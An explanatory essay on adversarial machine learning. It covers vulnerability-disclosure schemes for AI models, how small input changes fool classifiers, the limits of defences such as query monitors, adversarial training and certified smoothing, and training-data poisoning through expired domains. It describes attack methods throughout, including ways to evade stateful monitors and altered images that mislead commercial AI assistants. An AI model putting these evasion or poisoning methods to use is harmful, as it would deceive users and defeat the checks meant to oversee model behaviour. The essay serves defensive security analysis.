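On 19 March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published a vulnerability note, VU#425163, that applied to most of the neural networks then in use. Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can influence the inputs to a classifier trained this way can force it to give wrong answers, often with a change too small to notice. Such an attack took anywhere from seconds to weeks of computing time on ordinary machines.

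Readers normally use vulnerability notes to find out which products to update. CERT/CC listed no vendors in this note and notified none, because it did not concern any specific product. The severity ratings are dashes, and the score is the default 0. CERT/CC also pointed out that companies seldom disclose which learning algorithms they use, so readers could not easily find out whether a product was affected.

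CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution and recommended combining two partial defences. The first was to train and test the model on adversarial examples, which makes attacks much harder but still possible. The second was standard defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection around the model. On this point, CERT/CC wrote that a machine-learning tool "is not different from other software". Both sides can therefore cite the note, because it describes a flaw that nobody could patch, yet half of its advice is traditional security.

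### If an algorithm or a model received a CVE identifier

CERT/CC gave VU#425163 an internal number but no CVE identifier. In the 2020 study of vulnerability management, Spring and colleagues, who include three of the note's four writers, consider what would happen if it had one. They follow two hypothetical cases through the six stages of vulnerability management. In the first, the identifier belongs to the learning algorithm, gradient descent. In the second, it belongs to a single trained model, and their example is a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from two well-known object detectors.

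Discovery would change least, because researchers already look for these flaws. One tracker had counted over 1,900 papers on adversarial examples since 2014. Assigning identifiers to individual models raises a question of persistence, since some models exist only for part of a training run while others stay in use for years. Every machine-learning system would also have shipped with at least one unresolved identifier, because as of 2020 every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences.

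When a report arrives, analysts decide how urgent the flaw is. The scoring system, CVSS, gives them little help because it requires a "reasonable worst case", which is hard to settle for an algorithm that might sort holiday photographs or steer a car. Spring and colleagues still completed the CVSS form for VU#425163.

| CVSS question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | An attacker can cause the error remotely |
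| Attack complexity | Low | An attacker can automate the attack |
| Privileges required | None | An attacker can submit inputs without logging in |
| User interaction | None | The user doesn't have to do anything |
| Scope | Changed | Fooling the model changes what the car or robot around it does |
| Confidentiality | None | Spring and colleagues leave this harm aside |
| Integrity | High | The model gives wrong answers |
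| Availability | High | A car that changes lanes on an attacker's cue could crash |

The CVSS score is 10.0, the maximum. Spring and colleagues doubt that this is reasonable and suspect that CVSS is at fault. People also criticise it for handling medical devices and industrial equipment badly. By the same reasoning, most trained models would score above 9.0. If nearly every model is rated critical, a security team can't use the score to decide which one to deal with first.

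During analysis, a team looks for the root cause and for countermeasures. Researchers had not found the root cause in either case. With a single model, though, the team can at least suggest specific countermeasures, which nobody can do for gradient descent in general. To deal with the T-shirt, for example, a site could require staff to wear uniforms, or switch to infrared cameras, since a pattern that shows up as heat is much harder to make than a printed shirt.

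Coordination means telling the people who need to know before the public finds out. That is difficult here because no company owns gradient descent, and nobody has a list of the products that use it or contain a given model. Researchers would also be puzzled by an identifier for something they had known about for years, and some might stop sharing their models if they saw an identifier as a criticism of their work.

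Security researchers usually give a vendor time to prepare a fix before they publish, whereas machine-learning researchers tend to publish attacks without warning. Spring and colleagues are almost certain that these disclosure customs would conflict, but they decline to predict how the conflict would end.

The last stage is response, when an organisation finds its affected systems and fixes or shields them. Simple scans probably could not detect a vulnerable algorithm, so organisations might never link the identifier to a real system. Even if an organisation knew which of its systems were vulnerable, it might have no fix to install. It could still limit what those systems may do, or decide that they are not worth the risk. Spring and colleagues think this sort of reassessment may be the best response until researchers find better fixes.

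They then checked VU#425163 against the CVE rules of the time and found that it qualified for a single identifier, which the rules called for when nobody can use a specification or function securely. They compared this with floating-point arithmetic, the way computers handle decimals, which has known errors that cause vulnerabilities. Programmers have safe methods for this, so each program that gets them wrong receives its own identifier, but no safe method was known for training a model by gradient descent.

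Several analysts at CERT/CC still preferred a CWE category. They objected that the algorithm had no owner, that attackers can reach some models much more easily than others, and that many organisations must fix every numbered vulnerability promptly, which would be impossible here. Spring and colleagues did not settle the matter. They call the changes "simultaneously minor and revolutionary" because the rules could stay as they were but the new entries would stay open indefinitely.

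They reassured readers that they expected identifiers for models to add no more than several hundred entries a year. That estimate was already hard to reconcile with their statement that every trained model was vulnerable, and it now looks too low, because models flagged for unsafe contents alone already number in the thousands.

### One email filter that did get an identifier

Eleven days after CERT/CC published its note, a flaw in a machine-learning model deployed in Proofpoint Email Protection entered the CVE list with no such difficulty. The product scored incoming messages to catch malicious ones and wrote the scores into their headers. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an attacker who collected enough scores could build a "copy-cat" model, study it, and then write malicious emails that Proofpoint's model would rate favourably.

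This flaw fits the scheme because it belongs to one product from one company. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the entry, lists the affected versions as those up to 8 September 2019. The company could also address the flaw without retraining anything, by hiding the scores from outsiders. A weakness in gradient descent has no maker or version number, and hiding scores would not fix it.

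The severity scores are harder to defend. INCIBE gives 3.7 out of 10, or "low", under version 3 of CVSS. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Croatia's national response team, CERT.hr, shows a score of 4.3 under an older version, based on a partial loss of confidentiality and no effect on integrity or availability. That score reflects the leaked information but not the malicious email that the attacker hopes to deliver. Spring and colleagues counted a fooled classifier as a serious loss of integrity and reached 10.0. Both ways of scoring are defensible, but a security team that sorted its work by score would put one flaw at the top of its list and the other near the bottom, although an attacker ends up fooling a classifier in both cases.

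### Disclosure when no patch is coming

Lohn and Hoffman draw on cases like these to recommend that disclosures put mitigations first and reach users as well as vendors. Current guidance on disclosure is mainly about informing vendors so that they can write a patch. If the vendor can't or won't write one, the information matters most to users and their security teams, who have to decide whether to keep the system, restrict it or add a second sensor.

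Under its existing policy, the UK government does not disclose flaws it finds in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing a single flaw in such software brings no security benefit. Applying that reasoning to machine learning could leave users of a very large class of systems unaware of flaws.

They also recommend publishing more working attacks, because a security team needs to run an actual attack, not just a scan, to find out whether its own customised model is vulnerable. They consider this less risky than publishing attacks on ordinary software, since attacks on models tend to be unreliable outside the laboratory. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher to fool a model fails if the camera catches one frame at the wrong angle. That argument applies less well to language models, where the attack may be a paragraph of text that anyone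 can copy.

Moving responsibility to users has an obvious drawback, because users know less about the model than its developer does. Lohn and Hoffman accept that organisations may need larger security teams with a better understanding of machine learning. Many vendors, meanwhile, have not adopted the traditional practice of giving people a way to report vulnerabilities. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36 percent offered no reporting channel and only 18 percent explicitly mentioned AI risks. A new scheme for AI flaws would not help if nobody at the company reads the reports.

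### The schemes in 2025 and 2026

The CVE scheme has moved towards covering AI products but remains cautious about covering models. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, issuers must not base the decision to assign an identifier solely on a product's use of AI. They should assign one whether or not a fix exists, and lean towards assigning one when in real doubt. The rules still include the one that Spring and colleagues relied on, which gives a single identifier to something nobody can use securely.

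Under another rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, which makes many reports about models less likely to qualify. A single spam message that gets past a learned filter probably doesn't merit a vulnerability number, and the same could hold for many attacks on malware detectors.

A working group on AI, which began in August 2024 according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, has been trying to define which AI flaws the CVE system should cover. In October 2025 it showed the CVE Board a draft playbook covering prompt injection and flaws in how programs load model files (CVE Board, 2025). The group stressed that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves.

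NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends a stricter version of this position. NVIDIA argues that a fooled model is doing what its training made it do, and that the fault lies with an application that failed to control access or detect hostile queries. It compares the model to a database. After an injection attack, people blame the application that passed on the query, because the database worked as designed. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model deliberately trained to contain a backdoor.

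The comparison is useful for a case like Proofpoint's, where the application gave away too much, but much less convincing for adversarial examples. Programmers know how to keep commands out of a database query, so it is fair to blame an application that doesn't. An application can't be blamed in the same way for missing an altered image if no available method reliably detects one. NVIDIA describes CVE identifiers as a way to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but under the current rules, issuers are not supposed to wait for a fix. NVIDIA releases its own models, so it would benefit from a convention that kept identifiers off them.

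CWE has added AI weaknesses more easily, since a category needs no owner or patch. In 2020 it had one entry for adversarial inputs, and Spring and colleagues counted at least ten more that still had to be written. It has since gained CWE-1427, which covers applications that build prompts from input they have not made safe. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a copy kept by Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists this entry under the older category of command injection. One flaw of this type, in the software-development platform GitLab, has a CVE identifier with exact version ranges, like any other bug. Cisco reports that CWE's maintainers have also added AI cases to old categories such as SQL injection.

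How well this is working depends on what one counts. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues), a report from the security company Trend Micro, found 2,130 AI-related CVE entries in 2025. That is about 4 percent of the 48,171 entries for the year given in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Trend Micro's count includes flaws in the servers and tools around AI. Fluency Security (2025), using a much narrower definition, counted four entries in 2024 and thirteen in the part of 2025 it covered. Together, the counts suggest that the CVE list includes many flaws in AI software but very few in how models behave.

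Schemes made specially for AI have not filled the gap. The AI Vulnerability Database, which volunteers can contribute to, classifies security problems alongside other AI risks. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, it has public entries for 13 vulnerabilities from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and it doesn't cover problems that arise once a system is in use. Forty entries are too few for a security team to rely on, and the small number suggests that flaws in models are difficult to record under any scheme, even one designed for it.

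### Older flaws that nobody could patch

Supporters of the extension view reply that security has dealt with unpatchable flaws before. MD5, a function for fingerprinting files, has a CVE identifier because attackers can produce two files with the same fingerprint, and no patch to MD5 will prevent that. The current CVE rules cite MD5 when they allow for vulnerabilities that appear because computers have become faster. Flaws in communication protocols such as Bluetooth also have identifiers, and each flaw affects every product that follows the protocol. Lohn and Hoffman add the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors, for which fixes took a long time and reduced machines' speed. They also mention Windows XP, which parts of Britain's National Health Service were still running without available patches when the WannaCry attack struck in 2017.

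Many ordinary flaws never get a CVE identifier either. Spring and colleagues found that nine of the ten main web application risks on OWASP's list were types of flaw that normally go without one, such as mistakes in configuring a particular website. Website owners manage these risks by other means, so the lack of identifiers for models is poor evidence that models need a separate system.

These precedents make a strong case that existing schemes can record flaws without patches and help people live with them. They are less reassuring about whether AI flaws can eventually be removed. Organisations moved from MD5 to newer functions and could replace Windows XP with a later version of Windows, but CERT/CC could suggest no replacement for gradient descent. AI flaws can also be harder to mitigate. The standard advice for SMB, a file-sharing protocol with a long history of flaws, is to let only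 a trusted local network reach it. That would not work for a spam filter, which has to read mail from strangers, or a car's camera, which has to look at whatever is on the road.

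## Can existing controls stop inputs made to fool a classifier?

A system that accepts input from strangers can't keep attackers out, so its defenders have to detect malicious input or limit the harm when a classifier mislabels it. How well existing controls do either depends on how adversarial examples work, and a very simple classifier is enough to show the principle.

### How small changes add up

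Let $x$ be an input, written as a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, and let $f(x)$ be the label that a classifier gives it. In the definition that most research uses, an adversarial example is another input $x'$ for which

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne f(x)$$

In words, $x'$ lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ but receives a different label. Researchers often measure distance by the largest change to any single input value, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ means that no pixel changes by more than 0.01. The definition assumes that the original label was correct and that such a small change doesn't alter the correct label. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer a broader definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, however much it differs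 from an ordinary one.

A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels can be stored as 10,000 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It reports a person in the picture if the total is positive and nobody if it is negative. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a person scores 0.6.

An attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, which is negligible. But there are 10,000 of them, all pushing the same way, so the score falls by 1.0:

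$$0.6 - (10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01) = -0.4$$

The classifier now detects no one, although no pixel has changed by more than about three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.01. This is why a classifier can work well with a grainy camera and still fail against an attacker.

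Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that, as a general rule, if an input has $n$ numbers and the weights have average size $m$, an attacker who changes each number by $\varepsilon$ can shift the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The more numbers an input has, the less the attacker needs to change each one. Larger changes that still left the digits readable raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent when it had to tell 3s from 7s.

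A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but its gradient plays a similar role by showing which way to change each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on that explanation. It found that real networks behave in markedly non-linear ways even within a small distance of an input, and more so in the direction an attacker would choose than in a random one. The sum above shows how tiny changes can be enough to fool a classifier, but it may not fully explain why they work on a large network.

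### Glasses, road stickers and licence plates

Changing the pixels of a file is easier than changing what a camera sees. In 2016 Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, fooled face recognition with changes to the whole face that averaged 1.7 brightness steps per pixel, but only by editing the image file. Printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, which would obscure it. So they stopped trying to hide the changes and put bold patterns on glasses frames, which people don't find suspicious. Printing a frame cost about $0.22.

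When the three researchers who wore the glasses tried only to avoid recognition, they succeeded in at least 80 percent of images. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. A 41-year-old man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88 percent of images, but two of the six impersonations worked only about 16 percent of the time. The conditions favoured the attackers, who knew how the model worked internally and stood at a fixed distance from the camera, with neutral expressions, in a room without exterior windows. Sharif and colleagues think this setting is realistic for a door inside a building, but it is clearly less realistic for a street.

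In these tests, an ordinary setting that accepts a match only above a set level of confidence cut the success rate of the Jovovich impersonation to 48 percent and that of the two weakest attempts to zero. Two other attempts still succeeded 100 percent of the time.

Tencent's 2019 demonstration made a Tesla veer by using three stickers on the road. According to Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), the car detected the stickers as lane markings and steered into the lane for oncoming traffic. Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* adds that the team had first judged the lane recognition to have "good robustness", presumably because Tesla had trained it on broken and half-hidden lines. Being able to follow faint lines also made the car more sensitive to false ones.

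According to the abstract of their technical paper, which Schneier quotes in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, the researchers already had full control of an Autopilot computer. This gave them a large advantage. Tesla's replies show the difference between the two kinds of flaw. For the software vulnerability that let the team steer a car with a gamepad, Tesla pointed to security updates in 2017 and 2018. For the stickers, it mentioned no update and said the driver "can easily override Autopilot at any time".

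More recent work has tried to test attacks under less controlled conditions. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026) describes a frame that interferes with a licence-plate reader, tested at different distances and angles and in different light. The target was a single open-source reader whose workings the attacker knew. The frame's designers also required it to be legal on the road, since police can't easily stop people from using something that breaks no law. The threat of punishment, an organisational control, would then disappear as well.

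### Checking the input

Input validation would not catch the altered photograph, because every pixel value is still between 0 and 1. The attacker can't make a fully black pixel darker or a fully white pixel lighter, but only needs to lower the score by just over 0.6 and can do so while leaving nearly 4,000 pixels unchanged.

Cleaning the input as well as checking it, by rounding every pixel to the nearest tenth, does almost nothing to stop changes of 0.01 from fooling a linear classifier. If brightness values are spread evenly, a change of 0.01 pushes about one pixel in ten across a rounding boundary, and rounding turns each of those changes into a full 0.1. In a 10,000-pixel image, about 1,000 pixels then move by 0.1, which shifts the score as far as moving all 10,000 by 0.01.

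Researchers have proposed many subtler filters and detectors, but they tend to work poorly once the attacker knows about them. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three studies had shown by 2018 that a combined 18 defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. They explain that detectors often look good at first because any fixed method of making adversarial examples leaves statistical traces that a detector can learn. An attacker who knows the detector, however, can search for examples that lack those traces. This search no longer needs much human skill. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), AI agents broke 75 percent of published defences in simplified form, though they had less success with researchers' original code.

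Validation works better on inputs that must obey strict rules, such as records of network traffic, than on photographs, which have few such rules. A traffic record can't contain more packets than bytes, so an attacker who changes each number separately may produce a record that no real connection could generate. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* gives such dependencies between features as one reason these attacks are hard to carry out against network intrusion detectors.

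### Restricting access and limiting queries

The attacker in the linear example knew the model's weights. Keeping them secret helps less than one would expect, because an image made to fool one model often fools others. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used methods about a decade old to alter images with access only to public models. They then showed the images to commercial models whose weights are secret, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across hundreds of trials, the images made the models misidentify a person or overlook indecent content between 22 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the task.

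Earlier evidence was more favorable to keeping models secret. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* cites a 2021 study in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for those with full knowledge. How well secrecy works probably depends on how much the secret model has in common with public ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that current image models share many low-level features, which would explain why their changes carried over so well between models.

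Access restriction can also mean controlling who may use the model. Requiring a credit card or a registered key makes an attack more expensive and easier to trace. Some systems, which Apruzzese and colleagues call "invisible", never show outsiders their output, so an attacker may not learn whether an attempt failed, or why. These controls don't protect a product that an attacker can buy and take apart. Researchers studied a copy of the antivirus program Cylance and found text that it associated with harmless files. They fooled the program by adding that text to malicious files.

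Without a suitable public model, an attacker can still work by trial and error, changing an image a little, checking the classifier's answer and changing it again. Rate limits slow this down. If each account is limited to 100 queries a day, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes 100 days from one account, and the company may retrain the model in that time, forcing the attacker to start again. With 100 accounts, the same attack takes one day. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) notes that a company that blocks one account doesn't know that the next belongs to the same person. An attacker who prepares the image on a public model may need only a handful of queries, too few to reach a rate limit.

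Query monitoring can cover the content of queries as well as their number. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and raising an alarm when many are nearly identical, since attackers working by trial and error submit long runs of similar images. This is audit-log review applied to a model, and it works best when the model runs as a remote service. In the same paper, they described a way for attackers to disguise their queries.

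Later results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. In the tests reported in *MalProtect* (2023), a query attack on malware detectors with no monitoring succeeded over 70 percent of the time on average. Earlier monitors still let it through more than 60 percent of the time in most cases, while the MalProtect monitor, which checks more than the similarity between queries, reduced the success rate to about 18 percent. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) tested other recent monitors that had stopped almost every attack. When the attacker first worked out how the monitor behaved and then adapted to it, the success rate rose from nearly zero to nearly 100 percent.

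A defender can set a stricter threshold on the monitor to catch more attacks, but this also flags more ordinary customers, who may send similar images too, such as several photographs of the same product. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) shows that this trade-off limits how many attacks a broad class of monitors can detect at a given rate of false alarms.

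### Second sensors and human reviewers

A second sensor helps if it measures the same thing in a different way. The Tesla that followed the stickers also had radar, according to CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot*. But radar detects objects such as other cars and provides little information about paint on a road, so it could not effectively check the camera's reading of the lane markings. A detailed map of the lanes might have done so. Face recognition on the iPhone X combined a depth image with an ordinary one, which prevents an attacker from fooling it by holding up a photograph, yet Gilmer and colleagues cite a demonstration that defeated it too. An attacker who knows about both sensors has to fool both at once, which takes more work, though how much more depends on which two sensors are used.

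Human review is a better control than most, because people still see the usual adversarial example correctly. A guard who looked at the visitor's face would not mistake a middle-aged man in odd glasses for Milla Jovovich. But the guard has to judge the face independently, because a guard who only watches for suspicious behaviour and leaves identification to the machine will not catch the machine's mistake.

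People also make mistakes on altered images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that volunteers did about 25 percent worse on 2,629 altered images that had fooled a leading classifier than on the originals. If people correctly identified every altered image that the classifier got right, their overall accuracy would be about 90 percent. The images were tiny and hard to make out, so people would probably do better with full-size photographs.

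Human review also takes time. A driver has perhaps a second or two to notice that the car is changing lanes, and reviewers can't look at every image on a social network. For high volumes, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning* recommends having people carefully label a random sample of inputs to estimate how often attacks get through. If reviewers check 1,000 random images and find no successful attack, the true rate is very probably below 0.3 percent. The organisation can use this estimate to decide whether it needs an expensive defence, though sampling doesn't stop any particular attack.

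### Training a model to resist

The controls so far leave the model as it is. Adversarial training changes it, by looking for altered versions of the training examples that fool the model and training it to get them right. Where ordinary training makes the average error small, adversarial training makes the average *worst-case* error small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

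In the inner part, the maximum, the attacker looks for the change $\delta_i$ to example $x_i$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that does the most damage. In the outer part, the defender chooses parameters that limit the damage from that change. Training alternates between the two. In an early test by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, this training cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4 to 17.9 percent and slightly improved the model's performance on ordinary digits.

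On harder tasks, accuracy on ordinary inputs usually falls. The linear classifier shows one reason. It adds up 10,000 weak clues, and an attacker can tamper with all of them at once. Suppose training replaced it with a classifier that used only 100 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. The same attacker could then shift the score by only 100 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1, so a score of 0.6 would fall to 0.5 without changing the classification. But the discarded clues carried some information, and without them the classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs.

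Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers train and test against the best attack they can run. A stronger attack may later do more damage, and many defences have looked better than they were for this reason. Researchers therefore agreed on a common test. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and records its robust accuracy, the share of images the model still labels correctly. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still treats RobustBench as the reference benchmark.

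*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports the best results on the benchmark's three main tests, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain very small pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000. The method makes models that have already had adversarial training ignore small variations in their internal signals. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares results like MeanSparse's with those of the best ordinary classifiers.

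| Test | Largest change per pixel | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (about 3%) | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 (about 3%) | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (about 1.6%) | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the most robust model makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the best ordinary model. An attacker who changes each pixel by at most 3 percent still fools the robust model about a quarter of the time. That is a real improvement, since an undefended model would typically get almost nothing right under the same attack. These figures are averages, which can hide weaker protection for some groups of people.

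The comparison is slightly unfair to robust models because many of them use older designs. Across all robust models on ImageNet, the average gap is 17.9 points against the best ordinary model but 8.5 points against ordinary models of the same design. Bunzel also notes that the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024, so the list may miss later progress. Progress had been slow before that. Amini and colleagues set the CIFAR-10 record by raising it from 73.7 to 75.3 percent.

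### When a robust model is worth its cost

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* calculates when a robust model is worth using despite its lower accuracy. If an ordinary model is 95 percent accurate on inputs that aren't attacks, and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, a robust model has to be at least 94.05 percent accurate to be worth using. This assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model is equally accurate with or without an attack, and that all errors are equally harmful.

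The benchmark makes it possible to drop the generous assumption about robust models. Let $z$ be the ordinary accuracy that a robust model gives up, $r$ its accuracy under attack, and $k$ the cost of a successful attack relative to an ordinary mistake. The two models cost the same when the share of inputs that are attacks is

$$p = \frac{z}{z + k\,r}$$

For the CIFAR-10 models in the table, $z$ is 5.9 and $r$ is 75.3. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice only when attacks make up more than 7.3 percent of inputs. For ImageNet, the threshold is 16 percent. Few systems face that many attacks, though a spam filter might. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold for CIFAR-10 drops to 0.08 percent, or about one input in 1,300.

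The paper also puts training costs at 100 to over 1,000 times those of an ordinary model, and it advises most companies to use access controls, audits and regular retraining instead. It makes exceptions for products such as antivirus software, which attackers can study on their own computers, and for organisations whose data or model has already been stolen.

### Guarantees

Adversarial training offers no proof that a stronger attack won't succeed. Certified defences do, within limits. The best known is randomised smoothing, which makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input can only slightly alter the mix of noisy copies, so if the vote was lopsided, the winner can't change. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label gets at least a share $p$ of the votes,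 with $p$ above one half, the answer is safe against every change of length up to

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Length here means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With noise of 0.25 and 90 percent of the vote, $R$ is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. The attack on the 10,000-pixel photograph changed every pixel by 0.01, a length of 1.0, so this guarantee would not cover it. Covering it at the same noise level would require the winner to get 99.997 percent of the vote. With noise of 1.0, the winner would need only 84 percent, but noise that strong spans the whole range from black to white and would obscure most pictures.

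The guarantee also depends on sampling, so it holds only with high probability, and each answer takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the model. It doesn't cover changes larger than $R$, such as those made by wearing patterned glasses. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) concludes that the literature does not yet support using certified defences in practice.

### Whether tiny changes are a realistic threat

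Much of this research may address a threat that few attackers pose. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to use changes too small to see, and found no compelling example. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. People who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Defences that work only against changes within a small $\varepsilon$ don't stop any of these attacks.

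The record of incidents strengthened this argument. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) found that, after more than a decade of research, there was no documented case of a malicious attacker using gradient-based adversarial examples to cause harm in a working system. Apruzzese and colleagues, who had found only crude tricks on phishing pages, quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of such an attack is building a tool that produces many different adversarial examples without leaving a recognisable mark, rather than finding a single one.

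*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could do without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best, which is close to what fuzzing tools already do. This weakens the argument that attackers lack the expertise, but it doesn't explain why nobody has recorded such attacks.

Zhang and colleagues offer a better reply because they supply the example that Gilmer and colleagues could not find. People now ask AI assistants whether a news photograph is genuine, whether a medicine is safe or which of several watches to buy. If someone has invisibly altered the picture, the assistant answers honestly about something other than what the user sees, and the user has no reason to doubt the answer. A visible sticker would alert the user. The attack does have limits. An attacker who can't choose the question can't use an altered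 picture to make an assistant with access to current news say that a living celebrity died today.

These were demonstrations by researchers, so they show that the attack is practical but not that anyone is using it. The attack is still a problem for existing controls because the pictures are valid files, the attacker needs no access to the model's weights, and the human in the loop is the person being deceived. Zhang and colleagues recommend that companies stop presenting such answers as authoritative while the weakness remains, which would reduce the risk without fixing the weakness.

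## Can existing controls protect training data and models?

An attacker who can change a model's training data doesn't need to craft a malicious input later. Existing controls help if someone alters a file after its owner collected it, because the owner has an original to compare it with. A hash shows that the file has changed, a digital signature stops the intruder from replacing both the file and its hash unnoticed, and access control limits who can reach them. These controls don't detect a file that was already harmful when the owner collected it, because its hash and signature will still match.

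### Expired domains

Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, people who compile large image datasets often publish a list of web addresses with captions instead of the images themselves. Users then download the images, sometimes years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some of those addresses are on domains that have since expired. Anyone can buy an expired domain and put different images at the old addresses.

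At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough web domains to control at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images. That is roughly 40,000 images. On their own computers, Carlini and colleagues replaced only 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent, and trained a model on the result. The model mislabelled a picture they had chosen in 60 percent of trials. When they instead tried to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent, they succeeded over 90 percent of the time. These attacks needed images with suitable captions, from domains costing up to $1,000 in total, so $60 might not have been enough.

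The researchers also bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests that arrived. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs of earlier poisoning and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

An old control blocks this attack completely for anyone who uses it. The dataset's compiler publishes a cryptographic hash of each picture, and the downloading program discards any picture that doesn't match its hash. Six of the datasets now come with hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added a checking option to the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they saw.

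Few people had been using hashes to verify datasets. Two older datasets of faces included hashes, but only one of the most popular download scripts for the two datasets checked them. Three datasets released after Carlini and colleagues first published their warning had no hashes. This is good evidence for Lai and Spring's complaint that AI engineers have skipped ordinary security practices.

Hash checks also reject harmless changes, such as a website resizing its images. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard 62 percent of the images still available. Looser fingerprints can tolerate resizing, but an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its fingerprint matches, which is another form of the adversarial example problem.

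### Data that was harmful when collected

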